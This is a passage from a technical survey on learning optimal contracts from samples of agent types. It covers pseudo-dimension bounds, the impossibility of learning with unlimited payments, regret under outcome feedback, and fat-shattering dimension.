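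Høgsgaard removed the corresponding factor for linear contracts in January 2026 and presents that theorem as a step towards other classes, but the proof requires that rewards never fall as α rises. With separate payments, a higher payment for one outcome can lower the reward an agent produces, as it did with the quick video, so the argument doesn't carry over directly. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (June 2026) still cites the bound of Dütting and colleagues as the sample result for bounded contracts, so the gap appears to be open.

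### Menus

The principal can also post a menu of K contracts and let each agent choose one before he acts. The principal can earn more from a menu than from any single contract because agents with different skills choose different contracts.

Suppose that videos and podcasts are each worth 1 to a platform. A third of its creators can make a video at a cost of 1/2, and another third can make a podcast at that cost. The rest are generalists, who are equally likely to produce a video or a podcast at no cost and can't control which. The best single contract pays 1/2 for either format and earns the platform 0.50 per creator. The platform could instead offer a choice of two contracts, one paying 1/2 only for videos and the other 1/2 only for podcasts. The specialists choose the contract for their own format and work as before. The generalists have to choose a contract before they know which format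 they will produce, so they get paid only half the time, and the platform earns about 0.58 per creator.

To bound the pseudo-dimension, Dütting and colleagues treat each combination of a contract and an action as one option. An agent has Kn options, and his indifference between any two of them is a hyperplane in the Km payments of the whole menu. The earlier argument then gives

O(Km log(Kmn)).

This replaces the pseudo-dimension in the sample bound, so the upper bound on the number of agents needed is a little more than ten times as large for a menu of ten contracts as for a single contract. It is not known whether menus need that many agents. The bound grows without limit as K does, so it gives no guarantee for menus of unrestricted size.

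### Few samples, long searches

Half a million agents may be a realistic number for a large platform with ten outcomes to pay for, but comparing 10⁶⁰ contracts is infeasible. Dütting and colleagues give the size of a brute-force search as (m/ε)^O(m), which is manageable only when the number of outcomes, m, is very small.

The principal can reduce computation by using a coarser grid and sampling more agents. With three outcomes, a grid step of 0.0001 shrinks the grid from 10¹⁸ contracts to 10¹². Rounding then loses up to 0.02, which leaves less room for sampling error, so she needs about 278,000 agents instead of 157,000. With ten outcomes this doesn't help much, because even the coarser grid would have 10⁴⁰ contracts.

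The problem is easy when the principal faces a single agent whose type she knows. The survey by Dütting and colleagues describes the standard method, which finds the cheapest payments that would make the agent take each of the n actions. Each action requires solving one linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With many types, the principal no longer knows which combination of actions to aim for. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (2020) points out that the direct method then needs a linear program for every way of assigning actions to types. With 100 types and two actions, that is 2¹⁰⁰ linear programs, or about 10³⁰.

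Most of those assignments are impossible when there are few outcomes. With three payments, the 100 agents contribute 100 planes, which cut the space into at most 101³ regions, about a million. Each region requires one linear program, so the number of regions bounds the computing time as well as the pseudo-dimension. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the best contract can be found in polynomial time if the number of outcomes is fixed. The same is true if the number of distinct types is fixed, which would help a platform whose creators fall into a few groups.

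Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm finds the best contract in general. Castiglioni and colleagues' result that even rough approximation is hard applies to guarantees of a fixed fraction of the optimum. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* proves that finding the best single contract and finding the best menu are both APX-hard, which means that even getting within some fixed percentage of the best profit is NP-hard. According to *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (2022), this remains true when agents have only a constant number of actions.

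The learning guarantee allows an additive loss ε, which is looser than a multiplicative loss when the best profit is small. Castiglioni and colleagues also study guarantees that combine the two, of the form OPT/κ minus an additive term. Linear contracts achieve this with a term that shrinks exponentially as κ grows, and finding a contract with a term that shrinks any faster is NP-hard. A method that came within every fixed ε of the optimum in polynomial time would find such a contract, so the brute-force search's exponential dependence on m is at least partly due to the hardness of the problem. A principal with many outcomes and limited computing time may have to settle for the best commission, which is easy to compute.

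Menus are easier to compute if the principal can randomise. Each item on the menu is then a lottery over contracts. The agent picks a lottery, the principal draws a contract from it, and the agent chooses his action after seeing the draw. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) summarises the results for a known distribution with finitely many types. A polynomial-time algorithm can compute an almost optimal menu of lotteries, but no such algorithm guarantees any constant fraction of the optimum for ordinary menus. Dütting and colleagues leave the pseudo-dimension of randomised menus as an open question, so these menus lack a sample bound.

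Another option is to restrict the types. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (2025) develops efficient algorithms and sample bounds for agents who differ in only one number, such as their cost per unit of effort.

As before, a method that comes within ρ of the highest sample average adds at most ρ to the principal's loss. But it may return a contract that isn't on the grid, since solutions to linear programs aren't always round numbers. The grid bound doesn't cover such a contract directly, and the bound that does cover it contains log n. The profit-share argument, however, holds for every distribution, including the sample. The principal can therefore put the contract on the grid by adding a profit share of 0.001 and rounding the payments down to millionths. This lowers her sample average by at most 0.002, and the sample sizes in the table then apply for a final loss of at most 0.05 + ρ,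 however many actions the agents have.

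## Why does no sample suffice when payments are unlimited?

Bounded and unlimited contracts have the same bound on their pseudo-dimension, but the bound gives a finite sample size only for bounded contracts. Dütting and colleagues prove that no sample size is enough for unlimited contracts when there are at least three outcomes and two actions. For any ε below 1/4, any δ below 1 and any number N of sampled agents, no method of choosing a contract from the sample comes within ε of the best unlimited contract with probability at least 1 − δ for every population. This applies to all methods, not only those that use the empirical maximiser, and it holds even if the required probability of success is only 1%.

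### A large payment for a near miss

The proof uses two types of agent. In the version below, a project ends in a flop, a near miss or a success, and only a success is worth anything to the principal.

| | Flop (worth 0) | Near miss (worth 0) | Success (worth 1) | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common type, low effort | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Common type, high effort | 0 | η | 1 − η | 1/4 |
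| Rare type, any action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number η is tiny, say 0.0001. Suppose first that everyone is of the common type. Without any payment, agents exert low effort and the principal earns 0.50. To get high effort, she has to offer about 1/2 for success, because high effort costs the agent 1/4 and raises the chance of success by only about 1/2. She then pays almost every time, so she still earns only about 0.50.

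Paying for a near miss is much cheaper. Only high effort can lead to one, so a payment of 1/(4η) = 2,500 gives the agent an average of exactly 1/4 for high effort and nothing for low effort. He chooses high effort, and the principal earns 3/4 − η, or 0.7499. No contract could earn her more, since that is all the surplus he can create.

This is an extreme case of a general rule. According to the survey by Dütting and colleagues, when an agent has two actions, the best contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the desired action divided by its probability under the other action. It doesn't matter how often that outcome occurs. A near miss is perfect evidence of effort, so the best contract pays for it alone, however large the payment has to be.

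### When the rare type is missing from the sample

Suppose 0.3% of the population is of the rare type. About 5% of samples of 1,000 agents contain none of them. With such a sample, the principal sees only common types and offers 2,500 for a near miss. Every rare agent collects it, which costs her 0.003 × 2,500 = 7.5 per agent on average. She expected to earn 0.75 per agent and instead loses about 6.75, although no project is worth more than 1 to her. With η = 0.000001, the payment would be 250,000 and the average cost 750.

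She has not misjudged η, since full types reveal it exactly. A more cautious method would not help either. If she refuses to offer large payments, she falls short by about 1/4 whenever the population consists only of common types. She may draw the same sample of a thousand common agents from either population, and no contract is good for both.

To turn this into a proof, we need to show that every contract within ε of the best for common types makes a large payment for near misses. Let x be the payment for a near miss and s the payment for a success. (A payment for a flop only makes high effort less attractive.) The average pay for high effort is P = ηx + (1 − η)s. The agent chooses high effort only if

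P − 1/4 ≥ s/2,

and the principal is within ε of the best only if P is at most 1/4 + ε. Together these give s ≤ 2ε, so payments for success can provide only a small part of the incentive. Substituting this back gives

x ≥ (1/4 − ε)/η.

For any N, ε and δ, the rare type's share ρ can be made small enough that the chance of missing it, (1 − ρ)ᴺ, exceeds δ. With η = ρ(1/4 − ε), low effort, which earns at most 1/2, is not within ε of the best for common types. The method has to succeed when there are only common types, so if the sample contains only those, it must choose a contract with x of at least 1/ρ. Averaged over all agents, the rare type then costs the principal at least 1, while the common types bring in at most 3/4. She loses at least 1/4 per agent, but would have lost nothing by paying nothing. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, a share of 0.29% is enough, because the sample misses the rare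 type 5.5% of the time.

The published proof makes the chance of missing the rare type exactly δ, which does not quite contradict the guarantee. The payment it gives is also twice what its inequalities imply. The choices above fix both problems. The argument assumes that the method always picks the same contract from the same sample, but it also works for methods that randomise when δ is below 1/2.

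### The missing bound on values

Multiplying every value and threshold by a million leaves the pseudo-dimension unchanged, so the size of the values enters the general sample bound only through the factor H. When payments are unlimited, the principal's utility can be arbitrarily negative, so no finite H can bound it. Dütting and colleagues give this as the reason their argument for bounded contracts does not carry over to unbounded ones. Linear contracts avoid the problem because the principal pays out only part of what she receives, which keeps her utility between 0 and 1. Høgsgaard uses this fact in proving the bound for all commissions at once.

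Without H, uniform learnability fails almost trivially. If the rare type makes up 0.3% of the population and 0.2% of the sample, the sample average of a contract that pays x for a near miss is off by about 0.001x. For any ε, a large enough x makes this error exceed ε. This doesn't by itself make learning impossible, because errors on contracts that look bad do no harm. The impossibility proof therefore needs a contract that looks excellent on the sample but is ruinous in the population.

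Capping every payment at B restores the guarantee, with H equal to B when B is at least 1. The sample bound then grows like B². With B = 2,500 and ε = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of 4.6 billion agents for estimating even one contract with 95% confidence. That is probably far too pessimistic, since a contract that often pays out 2,500 is easy to rule out, and the values of one that rarely does so vary much less than their range allows.

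The required sample size must still grow with B, however. In the example with η = 0.0001, any contract within 0.05 of the best for common types pays at least 2,000 for a near miss. If 0.015% of agents are of the rare type, this costs an average of 0.30 per agent, which is 0.05 more than the gain from high effort. A sample of fewer than about 20,000 agents has more than a 5% chance of including no one of the rare type. For other large caps, the same calculation shows that the sample needs about eight agents per unit of B.

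The principal can also raise the cap as her sample grows, for example as the fourth root of N. The error in the averages is then of order N^(−1/4), which shrinks to zero, and the cap eventually exceeds the payments in any particular contract. So for each fixed population, she eventually comes within ε of the best unlimited contract. This is consistent with the theorem, because the sample size she needs depends on the unknown population. The cap grows slowly and reaches 2,500 only when she has sampled 39 trillion agents.

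### What a cap costs

Research on learning contracts usually assumes a cap on payments. *Learning Optimal Contracts* (2023), which studies a principal who sees only outcomes, compares her results with those of the best contract whose payments do not exceed a given bound. The cap makes the problem solvable, but it also lowers the standard she is measured against.

Suppose everyone in the example is of the common type and η = 0.0001. A cap of 1 on payments reduces the principal's best utility from 0.75 to 0.50, which she could also get by paying nothing. With a cap of 1,000, she can earn about 0.60 by paying 1,000 for a near miss and 0.30 for success. She needs a cap of 2,500 to get the full 0.75.

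Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?*, prove that any finite cap on payments can cost the principal almost 1/4, even with a single agent whose type the principal knows. Their example has the same structure as the one above, but the loss doesn't depend on rewarding a failure. The huge payment goes to an outcome that is as valuable as an ordinary success and becomes more likely with effort. Costlier actions also lead to better outcomes, and effort has diminishing returns.

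They also show that if each action gives every outcome either zero probability or a probability of at least η, then capping payments at 1/η costs the principal nothing. A higher payment on an outcome that can occur would cost more than 1 on average, and no agent brings in more than 1. For example, if every possible outcome has at least a 1% chance, the cap can be 100. The proof is for one known agent and does not extend directly to a population, where the principal may accept losses on some agents.

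For populations, we can limit the cost of a cap by comparing the best unlimited contract with the best commission. An agent's utility under a commission α rises with α at a rate equal to the expected reward he generates. At α = 0 he gets nothing. At α = 1 he keeps the whole reward, so his utility is the largest surplus he can create, and no contract can earn the principal more than that. Averaging over the population gives

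OPT ≤ ∫₀¹ r(D, α) dα,

where OPT is the value of the best unlimited contract and r(D, α) is the expected reward at share α. If the best commission earns the principal L, then (1 − α) r(D, α) is at most L for every α. The reward is also at most 1. Putting these limits into the integral gives

OPT ≤ L + L ln(1/L).

The gap L ln(1/L) is largest when L = 1/e, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. So a commission, and therefore a cap of 1, never costs the principal more than 0.37. (The introduction to *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* puts the possible loss from a cap at 1/2. Its theorem and proof give 1/4, and the calculation here rules out 1/2.)

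This also limits the range of errors the impossibility result can cover. Since 8,584 agents are enough to come within 0.05 of the best commission, they are also enough to come within 0.42 of the best unlimited contract in any population. Learning to within an error below 0.37 is impossible if agents can have enough actions. Chen and colleagues give a second example, in which the agent chooses from a continuum of effort levels. With its numbers adjusted, the best unlimited contract earns about 0.74 and the best capped one about 0.37, whatever the cap. Every contract that does much better than 0.37 must therefore include an enormous payment for some outcome, and a rare type that always produces that outcome makes the contract ruinous.

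A loss of 0.37 is large when the largest reward is 1, but the inequality gives a tighter limit on the loss when L is small. If the best commission earns 0.10, no contract can earn more than 0.33, and if it earns 0.01, none can earn more than 0.056. The possible ratio between the two earnings, however, rises from 3.3 to 5.6. Chen and colleagues prove that this ratio can be arbitrarily large under any cap, but only in examples where the best contract itself earns very little.

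### Tail assumptions in pricing and contracts

Sellers face a similar problem when buyers' values have no upper limit. Suppose a good is worth $1 to almost everyone but $10,000 to one buyer in 1,000. A price of $10,000 earns $10 per buyer on average, while a price of $1 earns $1. A sample of 100 buyers includes no high-value buyers about 90% of the time, which leaves the seller no reason to charge more than $1. For any sample size, high-value buyers can be so rare, and value the good so highly, that the seller misses almost all of the possible revenue.

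Research on pricing often avoids this problem by restricting the tail of the distribution, as Cole and Roughgarden did in their 2014 paper. A standard condition is regularity, which requires revenue to be a concave function of the probability of a sale. Let q\* be the probability of a sale at the best price. Concavity implies that a price with a higher sale probability q earns at least a fraction (1 − q)/(1 − q\*) of the best revenue. A seller who considers only prices that at least 5% of buyers would pay therefore gives up at most 5% of the best revenue. She doesn't need to know about the richest few buyers, and she can estimate the remaining sale probabilities from a moderate sample. The example with the $10,000 buyers violates regularity because revenue falls steeply and then rises again as the price goes up.

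Regularity limits how much a seller can gain from rare buyers, and a seller who misses the rich buyers still earns her dollar. In the contract example, rewards are already bounded, but a principal who misses the rare type can lose any amount. A useful condition for contracts would therefore have to limit how often unseen agents produce an outcome, relative to how often it occurs when the sampled agents do what the principal wants. In the example, these frequencies are ρ and η respectively, and the large payment costs ρ/(4η) on average.

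The principal can do without a cap on payments if she knows that every type makes up at least some share μ of the population. A large enough sample, with a size that depends on μ, then contains every type, and each type's share of the sample is within a small percentage of its share of the population. Any contract that breaks even on the sample pays at most 1 per agent there on average, so its average payment in the population differs from its sample average by at most a similar percentage, however large its individual payments are. But the principal has to know μ before she sees the data, and a platform with millions of creators, each slightly different, has no useful minimum share.

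## What if the principal sees outcomes and not types?

The sample sizes so far are for full feedback, where the principal sees each agent's type and can compute the value of every contract. Under outcome feedback, she sees only the outcome under the contract she offered. The number of agents she needs then rises from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε³ for linear contracts, and becomes exponential in the number of outcomes for bounded contracts.

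Different populations of types can produce the same outcomes. Suppose the principal pays nothing and 30 out of 100 agents succeed. The population could be 60% As and 40% Bs, in which case a share of 1/2 would get the Bs to work and earn her 0.25. It could equally well be 60% As and 40% agents who fail under any contract, in which case a share of 1/2 would earn her only 0.15. With a list of types, she would know which population she faces. Without one, she has to offer some agents a share of 1/2 to find out, and in both populations those offers earn less than the 0.30 she gets by paying nothing.

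### Regret

Studies of outcome feedback let the principal change the contract as she learns. In each of T rounds, she offers a contract, a new agent arrives and responds to it, and she sees the outcome. Her regret is the total amount by which she falls short of the best single contract in the class:

R_T = T × OPT − E[u(D, t₁) + … + u(D, t_T)],

where tᵢ is the contract she offers in round i. Regret counts what she loses while learning, whereas the earlier guarantees concerned only the contract she chose at the end.

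A regret bound still says something about that final choice. If she picks one of her T contracts at random and keeps it, her expected loss is the average regret, R_T/T. Suppose that regret grows like T^(1−1/k) for some number k. The average then shrinks like T^(−1/k), so it falls to ε after about (1/ε)ᵏ rounds. Regret of order √T corresponds to 1/ε² rounds, and regret of order T^(2/3) to 1/ε³. (For a loss of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, an average regret of εδ is enough, by Markov's inequality.)

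### Full feedback

Dütting and colleagues also study a version with T rounds in which the principal sees the agent's type at the end of each round. The type she sees doesn't depend on the contract she offered, so she has no reason to experiment. She can offer the empirical maximiser for the types seen so far.

For bounded contracts, she searches a finite set with representation error of at most 1/√T, which has a pseudo-dimension of order m log T. By the general sample bound, the contract she offers in round i loses at most

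C √(m log T / i)

for some constant C, with probability at least 1 − T^(−3/2). The chance that this fails in any of the T rounds is at most 1/√T, which adds only order √T to the expected regret. The sum of 1/√i over all rounds is at most 2√T, so the total regret is of order √(mT log T).

For linear contracts, the same argument gives regret of order √(T log T), and the calculation with reward levels removes the logarithm. The highest sample average is at least OPT in expectation, so the expected loss after N agents is at most the mean of the largest error, √(π/(2N)). Summing over the rounds gives a regret of at most 1 + 2.51√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the principal loses at most 252 in total, or about 0.025 per agent.

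### One contract at a time

Under outcome feedback, the principal faces what computer scientists call a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. It takes about 1/ε² trials of a contract to estimate its value to within ε. If about (1/ε)ᵈ contracts need separate trials, she needs about (1/ε)^(d+2) rounds, which corresponds to regret of order

T^(1−1/(d+2)).

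A standard method, the upper confidence bound rule, achieves this up to logarithmic factors. It adds a bonus to each contract's average so far, larger for contracts it has tried less often, and offers the contract with the highest total. Most of the results below differ mainly in d.

For linear contracts, d = 1, because a grid of about 1/ε shares contains a nearly optimal one. Zhu and colleagues use such a grid to obtain regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and prove that no method does better. Much of the difficulty comes from the randomness of outcomes. According to *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, a principal who could observe her expected utility from each contract she offers, instead of one random outcome, would have regret of only O(log log T).

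Ho and colleagues were the first to treat contracts with several payments as a bandit problem. Their algorithm divides the space of contracts into cells, samples from them, and splits the promising cells into smaller ones. Its regret has the form above, with d equal to a "width dimension" that is small for well-behaved populations. They assume that payments never fall as outcomes improve and that, of any two effort levels, one makes the outcome more likely to reach any given level. They measure regret against a chosen set of candidates, such as all contracts with payments in whole cents, and could not bound in general how far the best candidate falls short of the best contract overall.

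Cohen, Koren and Deligkas (2018), in *Incentivizing the Dynamic Workforce*, supplied such a bound for a narrower class. In their contracts, a better outcome pays the agent at least as much as a worse one, but the increase is never more than the principal's own gain. Their grid rounds payments up in a way that never reduces effort, much as rounding up a commission does. All agents are identical, though they may be mildly risk-averse. With k outcomes, the method finds a nearly optimal contract of this kind in order

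(4kH log(H/w₀)/ε)^(k+2)

rounds, where H is the largest reward and w₀ is a minimum wage.

Zhu and colleagues removed these restrictions. Their finite set of about (1/ε)^(2m−1) contracts works for any population, so d = 2m − 1 and the regret is at most of order √m × T^(1−1/(2m+1)), up to logarithms. With ten outcomes, that is T^(20/21), which is nearly linear. They also state a lower bound of order T^(1−1/(m+2)), so the number of rounds must be exponential in m. But their hard examples give the agent exponentially many actions, and they left open whether learning is easier with fewer.

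### Agents with few actions

*Learning Optimal Contracts* answers this for a single agent who has n actions and faces a contract in each round. The principal repeats a contract until she has a good estimate of its outcome probabilities. If they are close to those of an action already on her list, she treats the two actions as the same. Otherwise, she adds a new action to the list and starts again. She uses this test to locate the hyperplanes where the agent switches action, and once she knows the regions between them, she can compute a nearly optimal contract. Her regret over T rounds is at most of order mⁿ × T^(4/5), up to logarithms, which is polynomial in the number of outcomes m when n is fixed.

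Without a cap on payments, no number of rounds is enough even for a single agent, because the best contract may include a payment larger than any the principal has tried. Under full feedback, she could compute the best contract without a cap for that agent once she saw his type.

### The exact exponent for bounded contracts

*Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, September 2026) closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds. For a fixed number of outcomes m, the best possible regret is of order T^(m/(m+1)), up to logarithmic factors. This corresponds to d = m − 1, or (1/ε)^(m+1) rounds.

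Adding the same amount to every payment doesn't change which action is best for an agent, so one dimension disappears and only the m − 1 differences between payments matter. With two outcomes, the single difference is the bonus x for success. Let Q(x) be the probability of success with bonus x, and suppose it is 0.2 for x below 0.5 and 0.8 from 0.5 upwards. Raising the bonus from 0.49 to 0.50 then quadruples the probability of success.

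Ai and colleagues place the grid on the sum z = x + Q(x) instead. This sum is 0.69 for the lower bonus and 1.30 for the higher one, so the two are now far apart. Since Q never falls as x rises, two bonuses with nearly the same z have nearly the same x and Q, and therefore nearly the same profit. With more outcomes, z is a list of m − 1 such sums, and the same property holds.

The principal doesn't know Q, but she can adjust the bonus to bring z close to a target. She offers a bonus x and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. She lowers the bonus a little if x plus this number is above the target and raises it if the sum is below. With a target of 1.35, the bonus settles at 0.55. The algorithm runs one such search for each of about (1/ε)^(m−1) targets and uses an upper confidence bound rule to divide the rounds among them. The principal must observe which outcome occurred, not just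 the profit.

At first sight, the new upper bound contradicts the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues. With m = 10, regret of order T^(10/11) would be smaller than the supposed minimum of T^(11/12). The conflict arises because papers count outcomes differently. Ho and colleagues leave out the null outcome, which occurs when a worker declines the task. Cohen and colleagues also count rejection separately. *Learning Optimal Contracts* counts every outcome, as do Ai and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues count every outcome in their main text, but the construction behind their lower bound has m outcomes plus the null one. The table converts each result to ten outcomes in all, ignoring constants, logarithms and other factors that multiply 1/ε:

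| Result | Outcomes counted | d as stated | d for ten outcomes in all | Rounds at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, upper bound | all but rejection | k | 9 | 10¹¹ |
| Zhu and colleagues, upper bound | all | 2m − 1 | 19 | 10²¹ |
| Zhu and colleagues, lower bound | all but the null outcome | m | 9 | 10¹¹ |
| Ai and colleagues, both bounds | all | m − 1 | 9 | 10¹¹ |

The exponent in the third row is right, but Ai and colleagues found that its proof works only when there are two outcomes in total. With more outcomes, the agent would not take the action the proof requires. They give a different proof that works for any number of outcomes.

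### Why one agent is hard enough

Under full feedback, a population with only one type is trivial to learn, since a single sample reveals the type. Under outcome feedback, the lower bound of Ai and colleagues holds even with one type. The principal doesn't know how much each action costs the agent, and she can find out only by offering contracts that might lead him to take that action.

The construction is easiest to follow with two outcomes. The agent has about 1/ε actions, ordered by probability of success. Each time the bonus rises by ε, he switches to an action whose probability of success is higher by an amount of order ε. The actions' costs are chosen so that the principal never earns more than 1/2, whatever bonus she offers.

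Now lower the cost of one action by an amount of order ε². Neighboring actions differ by only about ε in their chance of success, so this small saving makes the agent switch to that action at a bonus about ε lower than before. The principal can then get the same chance of success for a smaller bonus, and earns about ε more than 1/2. To discover this, she has to offer a bonus in the right narrow interval. Everywhere else, the agent behaves exactly as before, so she learns nothing about the change from trials there. Even in the right interval, the chance of success changes by only about ε, so she needs about 1/ε² trials to detect the difference.

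With m outcomes, the agent has one ladder for each of m − 1 outcomes, and an action is a choice of one rung on every ladder. There are about (1/ε)^(m−1) combinations, and any of them could be the cheaper action. Each has its own small region of contracts, and the regions don't overlap. The principal may have to search every region, with about 1/ε² trials in each, or about (1/ε)^(m+1) trials in total.

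This argument also applies to a principal who cares only about the contract she ends up with, not the money she loses while learning. With far fewer rounds, she has run too few trials in most regions to rule out a cheaper action there, so any final choice is likely to be wrong.

### Ten outcomes

With m = 10 and ε = 0.1, full feedback requires on the order of m/ε² = 1,000 sampled types. Outcome feedback requires on the order of (1/ε)^(m+1) = 10¹¹ rounds, so a platform with 3 million creators would have to observe each of them under more than 30,000 contracts. An average regret that shrinks like T^(−1/11) is still about 0.28 after a million rounds.

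These figures leave out constants and logarithms. With those included, the earlier grid argument needs about 118,000 types to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, roughly a hundred times the figure of 1,000. The constants in the result for outcome feedback depend on m, and Ai and colleagues do not give their values, so the worst-case figure of 10¹¹ is only a guide to how fast the requirement grows.

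A principal who sees only outcomes has a stronger reason to use commissions. At ε = 0.1, learning the best commission takes on the order of 1,000 rounds, however many outcomes there are. She might do better to settle for that commission than to search for a bounded contract she has little hope of finding.

With ten outcomes and ε = 0.1, bounds that are polynomial in m don't necessarily help. For an agent with two actions, the regret bound in *Learning Optimal Contracts* converts to about (m²/ε)⁵ rounds, or 10¹⁵, which is more than the general method needs. With enough outcomes or a small enough ε, it needs fewer rounds than the general method. Chen and colleagues assume that costlier actions lead to better outcomes and that effort has diminishing returns. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* reports their regret as of order m^(11/21) × T^(20/21).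 This converts to about m¹¹/ε²¹ rounds, or 10³² with ten outcomes, and at ε = 0.1 it beats (1/ε)^(m+1) only from about 40 outcomes. *Harnessing the Continuous Structure* (2024) also uses diminishing returns, to reduce the number of rounds from exponential to polynomial for identical agents.

### When only the cost of effort is unknown

*Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions*, from June 2026, studies a case where the number of outcomes has no effect on regret. Each agent either works or shirks, and the principal knows the outcome probabilities of both actions. Agents differ only in θ, their cost per unit of effort. The paper uses m for the total number of outcomes.

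An agent works if his expected pay from working exceeds his expected pay from shirking by at least his cost of working. The principal can therefore describe a contract by this difference in expected pay, λ. Because she knows the outcome probabilities, she can compute the cheapest contract for each λ with a linear program. She then searches over only one number, so d = 1 and the regret is of order T^(2/3), even if an adversary chooses the sequence of agents. The cost of the cheapest contract can rise steeply with λ, so she needs an unevenly spaced grid over λ, but about 1/ε points are enough.

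If all agents have the same unknown θ, the regret falls to order √T, up to logarithms. The principal offers a contract that makes the agent work only if θ is below some threshold, and repeats it until she can tell from the outcomes which action he is taking. She learns from each test which side of the threshold θ is on, so she can estimate θ by binary search. She then pays slightly more than her estimate requires, in case the estimate is a little too low.

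Dütting and colleagues interpret the difference between the two kinds of feedback similarly. They argue that learning how types are distributed takes a polynomial number of samples, and that the exponential number comes from learning what outcomes each action produces. The June 2026 result fits that view, since the principal knows the outcome probabilities from the start. But it also limits agents to two actions, which could by itself explain much of the improvement. An earlier result by Bernasconi and co-authors, which the paper describes, allows more actions in a similar setting. Its regret is of order T^(3/4) and grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes, provided the agents' costs are not too concentrated around any one value.

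## Can the empirically best parameter be good without uniform convergence?

With full feedback, the guarantees for commissions and bounded contracts came from uniform convergence, which means that all the sample averages are accurate to within ε at once. The empirical maximiser then loses at most 2ε. If the empirical maximiser succeeds, the problem is learnable, meaning that some method comes close to the best parameter under every distribution. Both converses fail for some classes, because the empirical maximiser can succeed while many of the averages are badly wrong, and it can fail on problems that another method solves.

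In binary classification, though, the three properties are equivalent. Uniform convergence holds if the class has finite VC dimension, and no method can learn the class if its VC dimension is infinite. In the infinite case, the class shatters some set of 2N inputs for every sample size N. Suppose these inputs are equally likely and a fair coin toss sets the label of each. A sample of N leaves at least half of the inputs unseen and gives no information about their labels. Any method therefore mislabels at least a quarter of the inputs on average, although some rule in the class labels them all correctly.

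Learnability no longer implies uniform convergence when there are infinitely many possible labels instead of two. David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) cite examples in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*. They also construct a problem with only three possible losses that is learnable if some parameter is perfect, but not in general.

### A parameter that always wins

The simplest counterexample for real values is a small change to the memorising class. In that class, the empirical maximiser always picks a finite set of numbers over a constant option worth 0.9. If the constant option is worth 1.1 instead, the empirical maximiser picks it after a single sample, because no finite set is ever worth more than 1. This is the right choice under every distribution. The averages of the finite sets are as misleading as before, so uniform convergence still fails. Adding such an option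 works for any other class too, however rich.

*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) reports that Vapnik regarded such cases as trivial and excluded them with a stronger requirement, strict consistency. For every threshold c, once the parameters whose expected value is above c are removed, the highest sample average among the rest must approach their highest expected value. Setting c = 1 removes the constant option and leaves only the finite sets. Under a continuous distribution, their highest sample average is 1 but their expected values are all 0, so the class fails the requirement.

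Vapnik proved that strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, in which the largest overestimate shrinks to zero and underestimates don't matter. This seemed to show that the empirical maximiser needs uniform convergence except in trivial cases.

Contracts without a cap on payments give a reason to doubt that uniform convergence is necessary. No contract is best for every type, and some contracts' sample averages can be very far from their true averages, yet the empirically best contract still does well if the principal knows a minimum share of the population for every type. This example depends on unbounded values and a restriction on the population. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found examples in convex optimisation that need neither.

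### Fat-shattering dimension

A finite pseudo-dimension isn't necessary for uniform convergence either, even when all values lie between 0 and 1. Kearns and Schapire introduced the fat-shattering dimension, a variant of the pseudo-dimension that counts only differences in value above a chosen size.

Take s inputs with thresholds τ₁, …, τ_s and a margin γ > 0. A class γ-shatters these inputs if, for every pattern of s yes-or-no answers, it has a parameter p with

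F(i_j, p) ≥ τ_j + γ where the answer is yes, and F(i_j, p) ≤ τ_j − γ where it is no.

The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, written fat(γ), is the largest number of inputs that the class γ-shatters. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues prove in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* that a class with values between 0 and 1 has uniform convergence if and only if fat(γ) is finite for every γ > 0.

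In their example of the difference, the inputs are the positive whole numbers and the parameters are all functions whose value at x lies between 0 and e⁻ˣ. If the thresholds are small enough, these functions fall above and below them in every pattern on any finite set of inputs, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite. But at scale 0.01, an input counts only if its values can differ by at least 0.02. The inputs 1, 2 and 3 meet this condition, but from 4 onward no value exceeds 0.0183. So fat(0.01) = 3, and the class has uniform convergence.

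One direction of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose fat(γ) is infinite. Take a γ-shattered set much larger than N, make its members equally likely, and draw N of them. Some parameter's values are at least γ above the thresholds on the sampled inputs and at least γ below them on all the others. Another parameter does the opposite. The thresholds may be higher or lower on the sample than elsewhere, but this can reduce the error of only one of these two parameters. The other's sample average differs from its true average by almost 2γ or more, for any N.

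In the other direction, Colomboni and colleagues show that, for some constant c, all the averages are accurate to within ε once N is of order

(fat(cε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

This explains how linear contracts can have a pseudo-dimension that grows with the number of actions n and a sample complexity that does not. As the share α rises, the principal's utility from an agent can jump up, but it falls only gradually. Since no reward exceeds 1, it never falls faster than α rises. To drop from τ + γ to τ − γ, it needs α to rise by at least 2γ, so this can happen at most 1/(2γ) times between α = 0 and α = 1. The answer for one agent therefore changes at most 1/γ + 1 times, and γ-shattering s agents requires

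2ˢ ≤ s(1/γ + 1) + 1.

At γ = 0.05 this fails for s = 8, so the dimension is at most 7 for any number of actions. The same kind of count gave 25 for the pseudo-dimension with a million actions, because it had no margin to rule out tiny differences.

In general, fat(γ) is at most of order log(1/γ), so the sample bound no longer contains n. It still has a factor of log(1/ε), which is absent from Høgsgaard's theorem because the proof uses chaining.

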